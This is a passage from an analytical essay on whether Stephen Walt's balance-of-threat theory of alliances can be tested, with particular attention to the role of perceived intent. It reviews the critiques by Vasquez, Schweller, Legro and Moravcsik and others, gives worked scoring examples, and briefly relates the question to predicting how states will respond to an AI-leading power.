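# Is balance-of-threat theory too loose to test? The dispute over perceived intent and what it means for predicting responses to an AI leader

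## What balance-of-threat theory says, and what it means to test it

Balance-of-threat theory seeks to explain why states form alliances. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, set it out in an article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), and then in a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). It belongs to realism, the family of theories that explains world politics mainly by competition for power and security among states with no government above them. Walt claims that states tend to ally against whichever state threatens them most. This need not be the strongest state, because the level of threat also depends on where a state is, what its forces can do and what other governments believe it wants. Critics object to including this last factor, perceived intent, because they think it lets the theory fit any alliance after it has formed, without predicting which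 alliances will form.

### Waltz's theory and the coalition that did not fit

Walt was revising the work of one of his teachers, Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave balance-of-power theory its standard modern form, known as neorealism. Waltz starts from the absence of a world police force. No state can be sure of another's intentions, so, as the think tank Defense Priorities summarises the argument, none can count on goodwill alone and each needs the power to defend itself. Waltz inferred that states put security ahead of profit or expansion. If a middling state choosing between two coalitions helps the stronger one win, nothing protects it from its own partners afterwards. Secondary states therefore, "if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side", as Waltz writes in a passage quoted in Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). They are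 safer there and their partners value them more, provided the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. In this argument, states have reason to watch capabilities rather than intentions because they cannot verify intentions.

In the Fletcher Security Review interview *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt recalled learning this theory from Waltz at Berkeley, thinking it brilliant, and then finding cases it did not fit while writing a dissertation on alliances. The main one was the Cold War. In 1950, by the figures in Walt's 1988 article, the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and the Americans were also well ahead at sea, in the air and in deliverable atomic weapons. On Waltz's reasoning, the other industrial powers should have leaned towards Moscow, but Britain, France, West Germany and Japan allied with Washington, while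 the Soviet Union got weak states in Eastern Europe and the developing world. The imbalance lasted into the late 1980s, when the American coalition still led by more than three to one in output and nearly two to one in population. The largest shift in between, China's realignment with the West, had widened it.

Walt found the same pattern in the twentieth century's two largest wars. Britain, France and Russia began the First World War with 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States joined, the share opposing Germany and Austria-Hungary rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, the combined defence spending of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union was roughly 4.5 times Germany's. If states only wanted to offset power, they had no need to form coalitions so much stronger than their opponents.

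The Cold War puzzle is a little less clear-cut than the totals make it look. Waltz's prediction covers states that are free to choose, but West Germany and Japan entered the period under American occupation, and much of Eastern Europe entered it under Soviet control. Britain and France are better examples, and they are enough to pose a real difficulty for the prediction.

### Four sources of threat

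Walt repaired balance-of-power theory by replacing power with threat, which in his account depends on four things. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces. The United States produced 40% of world output in 1950, so on this count alone it was the state to fear. Proximity matters because a state can do more harm to a neighbour than to a distant country. The Soviet Union bordered on Europe, while the United States was an ocean away. Offensive capability is the ability to seize territory, which a rich or well-defended state may lack. Walt describes the Soviet military as designed for conquest. Perceived intent is how aggressive other governments believe a state's aims to be.

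Walt recently illustrated perceived intent with Finland and Sweden, which gave up long-standing neutrality to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia was weaker than the Soviet Union had been, but Walt told the Fletcher Security Review that Russia now appeared more dangerous and more willing to take risks.

These four factors together explain the Cold War coalitions. The Soviet Union was the weaker superpower, but it was nearer to the states that had to choose, better equipped to invade them and, with an ideology that Walt calls aggressive, apparently more willing to. Proximity and offensive capability alone would predict roughly the same coalitions, so the case depends little on perceived intent. The Finnish case isolates intent better. Finland was as close to Russia in 2022 as in 2012, and Russian resources had not grown sharply in between. The most visible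 change was in what Russia had shown itself willing to do.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Walt defines the two possible responses to a significant external threat. Balancing is "allying with others against the prevailing threat", and bandwagoning is "alignment with the source of danger". (Most later authors also count a state's build-up of its own strength as balancing.) Walt took both terms from Waltz, who used balancing to mean joining the weaker coalition and bandwagoning to mean joining the stronger. Britain's alliance with the United States in 1949 is therefore bandwagoning by Waltz's definition but balancing by Walt's, so a count of how often states balance is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

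Walt expects balancing to be much more common than joining the dominant power, and his 1985 article gives two reasons. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust in that power's "continued benevolence", so it is safer to join partners who cannot easily dominate their allies. A newcomer also has more influence in the more vulnerable coalition, because that coalition needs the help. The first reason is somewhat at odds with the finished theory. It assumes that no state should stake its survival on another's good intentions, yet in the finished theory governments side with the stronger United States partly because they think its intentions are better. Walt can answer that states only need to judge which danger is worse, without trusting anyone completely. That seems right, but he then has to concede that governments act on readings of intent that Waltz thought too unreliable to build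 on.

Walt treats bandwagoning as the exception and says when to expect it. Very weak states are the likeliest to do it, since they add little to a defensive coalition and a nearby great power can crush them before help arrives. A state may also have to accommodate the threat if it has no available allies, or if it is choosing late in a war whose result is no longer in doubt. Finland after 1944 is the usual illustration of the first two conditions. Urho Kekkonen, who later became its president, argued that an alliance with a distant great power would leave Finland on permanent alert at the Russian border, first to be overrun and with no say over war or peace. These conditions make the theory easier to test, because an observer can check a state's size and the offers of alliance open to it before it chooses. With them, the theory predicts that a fairly strong state with willing allies should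 not side with the neighbour that threatens it most while a war is still undecided, which is easier to refute than the claim that states usually balance.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that Walt's definitions bias the test in his theory's favor. Walt names two motives for bandwagoning, to buy off an attacker and to share the spoils of a victory, and gives Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 as an example of the second. But Italy saw a chance to gain territory and was not giving in to a German threat, so a theory of how states respond to threats does not cover that case. In addition, every state in the two regions Walt studied, the Middle East and Southwest Asia, faced external threats throughout. Schweller concludes that Walt has explained how threatened states react but has not produced a general theory of alliances.

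This looks correct, and it narrows Walt's finding without refuting it. Schweller also raises a case that is harder to classify, the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin. The pact fits two descriptions: Stalin was bandwagoning with Germany to divert an attack, or he was leaving France and Britain to do the fighting. So the response, as well as the threat, needs a definition that someone can apply without first deciding what the state intended.

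### Popper, Lakatos and the missing planet

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from two philosophers of science. Karl Popper held that no number of favourable cases can prove a general law, but an unfavourable one can count against it. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, and the more it rules out, the more severely it can be tested. Waltz's theory does fairly well by this standard. Walt could identify the Cold War as an anomaly for it because Waltz had said which side he expected secondary states to join.

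*Beyond Lakatos* (Abe 2010), a survey of how scholars of international relations judge their own progress, also lists three requirements that Popper set for a replacement theory: it should explain what the old theory could not, keep the old theory's successes, and predict facts that the old theory did not. Walt's theory meets the first by explaining the Cold War coalitions. It probably meets the second too, because the two theories agree when states are equally near, equally armed for attack and equally trusted, since the strongest state is then also the most threatening. The third is the hardest to meet. The Cold War coalitions don't count as new predictions, because Walt built the theory to explain them.

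Imre Lakatos thought Popper was too quick to reject theories. Scientists seldom drop a good theory over one bad result, and they are often right not to. They adjust a supporting assumption instead. Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, or "research programmes". A programme is progressive when its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating when each revision only accounts for the latest failure. Astronomy has a well-known example of each kind of revision. When Uranus departed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune there. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar problem with Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

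Perceived intent is a repair of this sort. Proposing it was reasonable when Cold War alliances did not fit Waltz's predictions, but whether it was a good repair depends on whether hostile intent can be identified from evidence other than the alliances themselves. John Vasquez asked roughly this question of realism as a whole in 1997 and judged the programme degenerating. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, replied in part that philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model. Abe gives a milder reason for caution, which is that Lakatos was assessing how programmes had fared in the past more than offering a rule for choosing between theories today.

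### Four charges, and what would answer each

The complaint that balance-of-threat theory is "too loose" can mean that it rules nothing out, that it doesn't specify how much each cause matters, that researchers judge intent after the fact, or that the theory is no longer realist. Critics often treat these objections as one, but a good answer to one may not answer the others.

The objection that balance-of-threat theory rules nothing out is about its logic. Steven David argued that insecure rulers in the Third World sometimes align with a hostile superpower to defeat more dangerous enemies, at home or abroad, that the superpower supports. David meant this as a correction to realism, but Schweller judges it consistent with Walt because the ruler is still acting against the most dangerous threat to survival. Schweller may be right, but if "threat" means whatever a ruler fears most, then siding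 with a threatening state counts as balancing, and it is hard to think of an alliance that would contradict the theory. A defender of the theory has to say whose threats count and name an outcome that the theory rules out.

The complaint about weights is that the theory can forbid some outcomes and still give no answer in the cases people care about. The abstract of Walt's 1988 article calls threat a function of the four sources but does not specify the function; Schweller calls it their product. Suppose two states are equally near and equally armed for attack, and someone scores the first at 9 for power and 2 for hostile intent, and the second at 5 for each. Adding the scores makes the first state the greater threat, by 11 to 10, but multiplying them makes the second the greater threat, by 25 to 18. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in any real case where one state is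 more powerful and another is more hostile, and those are the only cases in which Walt and Waltz disagree because of intent. The theory makes no definite prediction in these cases until someone fixes the weights, or at least a ranking, in advance. When all four sources point to the same state, it makes a definite prediction without weights.

Walt concedes in a note to the 1988 article that threats are hard to measure, and replies that power is too. He has a point, since Waltz also has to combine population, output and arms into one ranking. But a researcher can measure each of these without asking what anybody believes.

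After-the-fact coding is a fault in how people use the theory, and careful research could correct it. The debate over the 1930s shows how it can happen. Robert Kaufman argued that Hitler had given ample warning, that the democracies were slow to respond, and that Walt's theory had therefore failed an easy case. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this convincing, and it may well be true, but whether it supports the theory depends on the evidence for the ambiguity. The theory has passed a test if that evidence comes from what British and French officials wrote in 1936 and 1937, but the explanation is circular if the main sign of ambiguity is that nobody had yet moved against Hitler.

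Recollections are not much better evidence. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote that Britain had not objected in principle to a dominant group of powers in Europe until it turned aggressive. This is close to Walt's theory, but Grey published it in 1925, when he had the war to justify. The solution is a measure of perceived intent that predates the response, preferably from someone who does not know what the response was. Forecasters need such a measure more than historians do, because anyone predicting now how governments will treat the state that leads in AI cannot wait to infer the threat from their alliances.

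The remaining charge, which Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made in 1999, is that a theory that includes perceived intentions among its causes is no longer realist. Neither evidence from alliances nor better measurement could settle this, because a theory can predict well and still be mislabeled. Answering the charge requires a conceptual argument, either that beliefs about intent follow from the competition for power and security or that realism never excluded them. Some realists prefer to leave perceived intent out. According to an E-IR review, Motin's recent book on bandwagoning aims at a purely neorealist account and explains alignment with a potential hegemon by three other conditions: offensive capabilities (which here include Walt's factor of proximity), an existing conflict with a third rival, and great-power support.

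## Is the theory unfalsifiable? The logical argument and the replies

John Vasquez, a long-standing critic of realism, has made the fullest case that realists have made their claims about alliances impossible to refute. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) applied Lakatos's standard to the work of Waltz, Walt and the realists who later revised their theories. The *American Political Science Review* published the article with five replies, from Waltz; Walt; Schweller; Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder; and Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman. All five rejected his conclusion. Vasquez answered them in an enlarged edition of his earlier book, *The Power of Power Politics*, mostly in footnotes.

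### A bet that realism cannot lose

The article accuses realists of repeatedly changing the theory, not saying which version would sink the whole approach if it failed, adding supporting assumptions to explain away flaws, and having few strong findings. The book adds that a revision is suspect if it mainly introduces new concepts that make contrary evidence harmless, if it points to no facts beyond that evidence, or if none of its new claims has passed a test. A series of such revisions can also leave a family of theories with contradictory hypotheses, one of which is nearly bound to come true. Vasquez gives the example of a school that holds both that war is likely when one side is much stronger and that war is likely when the sides are about equal. He compares this to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose", because the school can claim support whatever happens.

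Waltz wrote that balance-of-power politics prevail wherever states have no government above them and wish to survive. Walt then examined alliances, mostly in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found states balancing against threats rather than against power. Vasquez saw this as a plain refutation of Waltz. Walt called his theory a refinement, but Vasquez thinks the phrase "balance of threat" hid the refutation by keeping the word "balance" for behaviour that Waltz had not predicted.

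Before Walt wrote, a state that sided with the strongest power counted against the realist claim about balancing. Afterwards, the same choice could support the claim if a weaker state looked more dangerous. Vasquez is right that this leaves fewer outcomes that would count against realists as a group. But some outcomes could still count against Walt's own theory, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction between his theory and realism as a whole.

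### Joining for profit and waiting for others

The next item in Vasquez's series is Schweller's 1994 article. Schweller argues that states balance and bandwagon for different reasons, so the two are not opposite responses to the same threat. States balance to keep what they have, though most would rather avoid the sacrifices this requires. They usually bandwagon to get something they want, and they can do so even when no one threatens them. He therefore drops Walt's definition and uses "bandwagoning" for any decision to join the stronger side, particularly for gain.

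In most of Schweller's examples, one state offers another a reward for its support. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France won over England by promising a subsidy of £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary, and he also paid several German princes. In 1805 Napoleon promised to enlarge the power of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria was to supply 20,000 troops. Schweller calls it "jackal" bandwagoning when a smaller aggressor follows a larger one for a share of the spoils. He also argues that a state caught between two coalitions that look equally dangerous may join the stronger one simply to be on the winning side, so that power rather than threat determines its choice.

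From this, Schweller builds a rival theory in which alignment depends mainly on whether states' political goals are compatible. Satisfied states join the coalition that defends the existing order, even when it is the stronger one, and dissatisfied states join a rising challenger. Vasquez observes that Schweller blames Waltz, rather than realism itself, for the missing balancing. Balancing against power, balancing against threat and bandwagoning can now each count as support for some version of realism. Michael Mastanduno's finding that the United States answered threats in security policy but pursued power in economic policy gave Vasquez a further example.

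But Schweller's theory does predict which states will bandwagon, and an observer can use it if there is evidence of a state's dissatisfaction before it chooses a side. There was such evidence for Italy in the 1930s, since Mussolini wanted control of the Mediterranean and Hitler supported that aim while Britain and France did not. The danger is that analysts will infer dissatisfaction from the decision to join the challenger, which would repeat the problem with hostile intent. Vasquez also points out that Schweller later confined the claim to great powers that want change and face no threat, although several of his examples, such as Prussia and Austria under Napoleon, were under threat. Russia in 1807 is hard to place on either account, because Napoleon had just beaten its army at Friedland and then offered the tsar new territory.

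Waltz argued that balancing goes wrong in two opposite ways when a system has several great powers (multipolarity). States may tie themselves to reckless allies they cannot do without, as he thought they did before 1914, or leave others to stop an aggressor, as he thought they did before 1939. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call these errors chain-ganging and buck-passing. Either error supported Waltz's point, since he only wanted to show that such systems are unstable, but anyone predicting what a particular government will do needs to know which one to expect. Christensen and Snyder object that an explanation that can account for "any policy and its opposite is no explanation at all".

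Christensen and Snyder add one variable, whether leaders believe that military technology favours attack or defence. If attack looks easy, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners have to fight alongside it. If defence looks strong, the ally can probably hold out, war will be long and expensive, and each state would rather let someone else fight it. They deny that this is an ad hoc rescue, because the number of great powers and the perceived advantage should together yield a prediction, other things being equal.

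Vasquez objects that it is hard to measure whether leaders thought attack or defence had the advantage. In 1938 the French general staff feared that Germany would destroy France's air force within days, and Neville Chamberlain thought bombers a formidable offensive weapon, yet Christensen and Snyder say leaders in this period believed in defence. The answer can differ between military services and theatres of war, so a researcher can pick the one that fits the theory. Christensen and Snyder suggested asking instead whether leaders expected a short war or a long one. That question is better suited to archival research, though Vasquez thinks it moves the theory further from power and into psychology.

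Their theory can also fail a test. James Morrow argued that leaders in the 1860s believed in the offensive, yet threatened states did not chain themselves together in the wars of 1866 and 1870. Christensen later narrowed the claim to front-line states that were no stronger than their opponent. A critic can fairly call that a retreat, but it was possible only because the original theory ruled something out.

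Buck-passing causes a separate problem for Walt. A threatened government that sees the danger but waits for willing allies to deal with it has not bandwagoned, because it has not aligned with the threat. If its eventual entry into the war counts as balancing, almost any delay can count as balancing too. Christensen and Snyder asked in their 1997 reply how Germany could have lost the Second World War if no one had balanced against it. Vasquez answers that states which are invaded generally end up in the war. He wants evidence that governments chose to check the threatening state over the alternatives open to them. That seems the least a test could require, and it holds the response to the same standard that critics usually apply to intent.

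### What the theory rules out without weights

Walt's theory was already loose before later realists revised it. In *The Origins of Alliances* he concedes that one "cannot determine a priori" which source of threat will matter most in a given case, and expects only that all of them will usually play some part. He nevertheless claimed, in a passage that Schweller quotes, to offer "greater explanatory power with equal parsimony". Robert Keohane, a prominent critic of neorealism, reviewed the book in *International Security* in 1988 and saw a drawback in replacing power with threat, which is a broader and less precise idea.

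An invented example shows how much precision the theory loses by not specifying weights, and how much it keeps. A middle power has to decide which of its neighbours to ally against. The table gives each neighbour's score from 0 to 10 on each of Walt's four sources of threat, and the last two columns give its weighted average under two sets of weights.

| State | Power | Proximity | Offence | Intent | Equal weights | 0.7 on power, 0.1 on each of the rest |
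| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 4.9 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

A is strong, distant and fairly well trusted, while B is weaker, close and hostile. With equal weights, B is the greater threat and the country should ally with A. If power gets enough weight, A becomes the greater threat and the country should ally with B instead. Suppose w is the weight on power and the other three sources share the remainder equally. A then scores 9w + 11(1 − w)/3 and B scores 4w + 7(1 − w), which are equal when w is 0.4. An analyst who puts 0.35 on power and another who puts 0.45 on it will therefore make opposite predictions from the same evidence, and each can claim to be applying Walt's theory.

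C, however, scores at least as high as A on every source of threat. No set of positive weights can make A more threatening than C, and multiplying the scores instead of adding them doesn't change the order. (If power took all the weight, they would tie.) So if the country joins C against A when A is willing to help and no war is already decided, its choice counts against the theory whatever the weights are. This answers the charge that balance-of-threat theory rules out nothing.

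If the four scores were independent and there were no ties, such a clean comparison, with one of two states leading on all four, would occur about one time in eight. With only Walt's three material sources it would occur one time in four, and with power alone it would always occur. Real scores are surely not independent, since rich states tend to have capable armies, so the true shares are probably higher. As a rough estimate, though, adding intent halves the number of cases in which the theory yields a prediction without weighting the sources.

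The comparison so far takes the scores as given. Suppose the country does join C, and the analyst then decides that C must have looked friendly after all and cuts its intent score from 8 to 1. C no longer leads A on every source of threat, so the result now depends on the weights. With 0.85 on intent and 0.05 on each of the others, A is more threatening, by 2.6 to 2.05. With equal weights C still leads, by 6.25 to 5, so saving the theory here takes both a new score and a convenient choice of weights. Saving it is easier if the scores are multiplied, because an intent score of 0 then reduces C's threat to 0, however large its army is.

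An analyst who fixes the weights can still change the result by choosing different scores. Under equal weights B was more threatening than A, but raising A's score for intent from 2 to 8 lifts its average to 6.5, just above B's 6.25. Missing weights and unconstrained scores are therefore separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. An analyst who sets the weights beforehand still needs a measure of intent that predates the alliance.

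Walt's concession does not necessarily make the theory unfalsifiable. Few theories in social science come with weights, and researchers commonly estimate them from one set of cases and then test them on another. The theory's logic allows this, but it only works if the weights are reasonably stable, and Walt says that the most important source of threat can differ from case to case. If proximity matters most in one alliance and intent in the next, and there is no way to know in advance which it will be, estimates from old cases don't help predict a new one. A defender would do better to say what makes the weights change. For instance, small states might care most about proximity and great powers about aggregate power, which a researcher could check.

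### Does the charge depend on Lakatos?

Walt dismissed Lakatos's model, citing Larry Laudan and Stephen Toulmin among others. He added that Vasquez's reading of it "would justify abandoning most (if not all) social science theory".

Vasquez replies that a programme fails this standard only after several revisions have each produced no new claim that survives a test. He adds that he is using Lakatos's advice on how to treat supporting assumptions, not his history of science, and that political scientists cite Lakatos constantly. The last point is weak, because citations that don't engage with a method are little evidence that it is sound. *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, a Chinese-language article on the misuse of Lakatos in international relations, reports that the Elmans counted 100 journal articles in the field that cited him between 1971 and 1997. Of these, 84 did not discuss what is distinctive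 about his method.

Vasquez can make his case without Lakatos, using only the ordinary rule that evidence which prompted a revision cannot also test it, because whoever made the revision already knew the result. Walt objected that an adjustment which resolves an anomaly is still an advance, even if it leads to no other new facts, because it answers a puzzle. That is a fair point about understanding the past. If governments allied with Washington because Moscow frightened them more, Walt has told us something about the Cold War that Waltz had not. But his objection gives no reason to expect the theory to work on the next case.

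### A quarrel in the family

The strongest reply in defense of balance-of-threat theory is that Walt and other realists can disagree without making their theories untestable, just as two economists can make opposite forecasts about inflation and both forecasts can be tested. Vasquez treats the realists' disagreements as evidence of decay, but he accepts variety in principle, as long as the theories were not built merely to absorb bad results and do not mostly contradict one another. He complains that realism as a whole would survive a failed test, but he concedes that any one version of it may fail, which nearly settles the question of whether Walt's theory is falsifiable.

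The table compares the three theories of alignment. In each row, the country has willing allies and a real choice.

| What a country does | Waltz | Walt | Schweller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A satisfied state allies against a challenger that is both the strongest and the most threatening | For | For | For |
| A satisfied state joins the strongest state, which defends the existing order, against a weaker but more threatening challenger | Against | For | For |
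| An unthreatened, dissatisfied state joins a stronger challenger for gain | Against | Outside the theory | For |
| A satisfied state joins a challenger that is both the strongest and the most threatening | Against | Against | Against |

Each theory has at least one row that counts against it, and the last row counts against all three. Vasquez's warning about how realists count successes is sound, and it applies to someone who reports the second or third row as a success for "realism" without saying which version of realism.

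The Elmans come closest to the fault Vasquez describes. In a 1995 exchange with a historian who had found balancing rare, they argued that bandwagoning, expansion, preventive war and hiding from danger could all fit neorealist assumptions. Vasquez replies that the only evidence left against neorealism would then be states that put others' interests before their own. In *Lakatos and Neorealism*, Elman and Elman (1997) answered that he had misstated Lakatos's criteria and confused the neorealist programme with the proposition that balancing is common. They are right that the two are different. But if neorealism has no commitment to balancing, it implies very little about alliances, and the defence does not help Walt, who is committed to balancing.

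They had also argued that scientists should keep a theory until a better one comes along. Vasquez thinks this favors whichever approach is already dominant, through inertia, and that a new version of realism shouldn't count as the only available rival. This argument is about when to abandon a theory. A researcher can find that balance-of-threat theory has failed a test and still use it because nothing better is available. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon suggests that scholars could get past the dispute by studying balancing as a subject in its own right instead of treating it as part of realism.

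### Has it found anything new?

Walt also claimed that his work had turned up new facts, including that states had not balanced against the United States during the Cold War and that the countries of Eastern Europe had not balanced against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez argues that neither counts as new, because any failure to balance against power is part of the contrary evidence that the theory exists to explain.

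He is right about the Cold War, which was the puzzle Walt began with. Eastern Europe is less clear. Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos's ideas, argued in 1973 that a known fact can still be new for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. His best-known example is the long-familiar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained even though Einstein had not designed the theory around it. By that standard, an old alliance can test a new theory, and the small states of Eastern Europe can test Walt's if he arrived at his conditions for bandwagoning, that a state is weak and has no useful allies, before he looked at them.

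Vasquez's blanket rule therefore excludes too much. But even if the Eastern European cases count as a test, they support those conditions more than they support perceived intent.

Walt also complained that Vasquez called the theory both a devastating challenge to Waltz and a mere change of label. Vasquez replies that the evidence, not the theory, is what devastates Waltz, and that the new label makes the damage look smaller. This removes the contradiction but understates what Walt's theory adds. If it were only a new label, it should predict the same alliances as Waltz's theory. In the case of A and B above, however, Waltz's theory predicts that the government will ally against A, while Walt's, with equal weights, predicts that it will ally against B.

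### Conditions, and explanation without prediction

Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, thought the whole test was misconceived. States have both balanced and bandwagoned, so the useful question is under what conditions they do each. In his view, the newer realists had refined Waltz's theory by adding facts about individual states, which turned it from a theory of the international system into one of foreign policy.

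In his rejoinder, Vasquez accepts that a theory's claims can have conditions, and he gives a rule for telling good conditions from bad ones. If half of a set of cases fit the balancing claim and half do not, a researcher could call the states that balanced "prudent" and the rest "impaired", then announce that the claim holds for prudent states. This explains nothing unless the researcher can sort the states before seeing what they did, has a reason why the two groups should differ, and predicts something beyond the original cases.

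Walt's conditions for bandwagoning do reasonably well by this rule, since an observer can check them beforehand. There is a good reason to include perceived intent, because governments plainly have more to fear from a state that means to attack them. But "States balance against those they see as hostile" meets the rule only if someone can say who looked hostile before the alliances formed. Otherwise it has the same problem as "prudent" and "impaired."

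In *Evaluating Theories* (1997), Waltz replied that explanation, not prediction, is the ultimate test of a theory, and that test results are always open to question because what counts as a fact depends partly on theory. He has a point, since geologists explain earthquakes well but cannot say when the next one will come. But their explanation of an earthquake would be wrong if there were no fault where it placed one, and an explanation of an alliance must also be open to being shown wrong. Christensen and Snyder, who side with Waltz in this dispute, had already said the same of explanations that fit both a policy and its opposite. Waltz's reply may work as a defense of his own theory, which concerns the system as a whole and leaves room for individual governments to err. It works less well for Walt's, because Walt set out to explain which side particular states choose. Waltz also thought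 that Walt had mistaken an application of Waltz's theory for a new theory. Testing could not settle that objection, because it concerns what kind of theory Walt's is.

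## Is a theory that includes intentions still realist?

Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, had already set out the view of theory behind his objection to Walt. He distinguishes theories of international politics, which explain why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, from theories of foreign policy, which explain why such states behave differently. Economists similarly separate theories of markets from theories of firms. Waltz's own theory covers the pressure that states put on one another and leaves out their internal workings, including their motives. He argued that adding threat would bring those internal factors back in and produce a different theory.

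This seems at odds with his later complaint, in *Evaluating Theories*, that Walt had only applied the existing theory. The two statements are consistent if Waltz was distinguishing a theory from an analysis that applies it. Anyone who applies his theory to a real alliance needs a lot of information that the theory omits, possibly including which states look hostile. But Walt made hostility a general cause of alliances, so by the 1996 standard he did have a new theory of foreign policy.

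Jackson, in *Analyticism*, is closer to Waltz. He thinks scholars have misunderstood Waltz's book by adding factors to it, including perceptions in Walt's case, to get falsifiable predictions about particular states. That may be right about the book, but it is a weak criticism of Walt, whose aim was different. Waltz concedes that his theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures outweigh internal ones, which he says seldom happens. This leaves open whether a theory of foreign policy that includes perceived intent is realist.

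### Three assumptions and three rivals

Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, argued that a theory that includes intentions is no longer realist. They admired much of the research by Walt, Snyder, Schweller and other realists, but thought these scholars were wrong to credit it to realism. In their view, a family of theories such as realism needs core assumptions that are coherent and distinctive. Coherent assumptions contradict neither one another nor the extra assumptions that researchers add to explain a case. Distinctive assumptions separate the family from its rivals, so that researchers can test one family against another.

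They propose three core assumptions for realism:

1. The actors are unified and rational, and no government stands above them. Today they are states, but they could be tribes or city-states.
2. States have fixed preferences that conflict with one another. World politics is a continual bargain over scarce goods.
3. Material resources decide the outcome. A state with more of them can threaten or pay others more cheaply, so it gets more of what it wants.

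The second assumption is less extreme than it sounds. It holds if interests conflict on average and governments, unable to tell which rivals are dangerous, act as if all of them were, even if some pairs of states do not have opposed interests. Most of the theory's explanatory power comes from the third assumption, because the other two describe conditions that never change and so cannot explain why states ally at one time and not at another.

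Legro and Moravcsik say that many recent realists have kept little more than the assumptions that states are rational and that there is no world government. They call this "minimal realism" and object that nearly every other school accepts these assumptions too. Minimal realism excludes theories that assume irrational states, altruistic states or a world state, but hardly any scholars defended such theories. The table gives Legro and Moravcsik's account of realism and its rivals.

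| Family of theories | What explains changes in behaviour | When states balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realist | Material resources | Against power |
| Liberal | What states want, which depends on their societies and domestic politics | Against aggressor states |
| Epistemic | Shared beliefs about the world and about which policies work | When they believe balancing will work |
| Institutionalist | International institutions and the information they provide | Within institutions |

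All four families therefore expect some balancing. On this account, Walt's finding that states balance much more often than they bandwagon is important, but it doesn't show that realism is correct.

### The case against Walt

Perceived intent conflicts with the third assumption because it can change while material power stays the same. Legro and Moravcsik also ask why Western governments thought the Soviet Union was aggressive. A liberal would point to what Soviet leaders wanted and the kind of regime they ran, while an epistemic theorist would point to each side's beliefs about strategy. Walt does not choose between these explanations, and neither is realist by Legro and Moravcsik's definition.

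Legro and Moravcsik also criticize how Walt tested his theory. Walt considered ideology as a rival explanation of alliances and found it weak, but he tested the claim that governments ally with others who profess the same doctrine, which they say hardly anyone in the field believes. The more common claim is that states ally against ideologies that look aggressive and with those that look harmless. Walt counts that as perceived intent, so it becomes part of his theory when it should have been tested as a rival. For example, pan-Arabism and the Soviet demand that other communist states follow Moscow's lead are both important to his explanations.

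Suppose a king allies with a distant power against a neighbouring republic whose leaders call for the overthrow of all kings. Walt would say that the king balanced against a hostile neighbour, and someone who thinks ideology drives alliances would say that the king feared a revolutionary doctrine. Both explanations predict the alliance, so more cases like it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A researcher would need cases where the two predictions differ, such as a republic that preaches revolution but has shown no interest in acting on it. This seems to be Legro and Moravcsik's best point, because it identifies a weakness in Walt's evidence that remains whatever "realism" means.

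Their main example is less convincing. They say that perceived intent and geography reversed the prediction that Cold War allies would side against the United States. But they list geography and military technology among the more clearly realist causes, and intent adds little to the explanation of the Cold War case once those two are counted. So the case may support realism even on their narrow definition.

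Legro and Moravcsik agree with much of what Vasquez wrote but disagree with him on several points. They do not treat disagreement among realists as a sign of decay. They think balancing is a poor test of realism because rival families of theory predict it too. They also reject what they take to be his view that realism has no developed alternatives, and they want to repair realism by narrowing it. They think many of the recent revisions of realism succeeded, but as evidence for liberal, epistemic and institutionalist theories.

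### Threat and identity

Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states are and what they want, have their own reasons for claiming Walt's theory. Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, argues that the meaning of power depends on interests and that interests depend largely on ideas. He has pointed out elsewhere that five hundred British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones, although material power alone would suggest the opposite. The difference comes from who Americans think the British and the North Koreans are, so on this view a government's sense of identity comes before its judgement of threat. Michael Barnett makes this argument about the Middle East, the region Walt studied most closely.

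Walt sometimes comes close to saying this too. Legro and Moravcsik quote a passage in which he says the most important source of power in the Arab world is the ability to manipulate one's own image and the images of one's rivals. If rulers can make a rival threatening by persuading other Arab elites that it has betrayed the Arab cause, then perceived intent depends partly on arguments about who belongs to the Arab community.

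This exposes a gap in balance-of-threat theory, though not necessarily a mistake. Epidemiologists could show that smoking causes cancer without explaining why people smoke, and Walt can show that perceived hostility causes alliances without explaining where the perception comes from. But the gap matters to forecasters, because if identity largely determines who looks hostile, they could measure identity from sources such as school textbooks or speeches years before any alliance forms.

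### The replies of 2000

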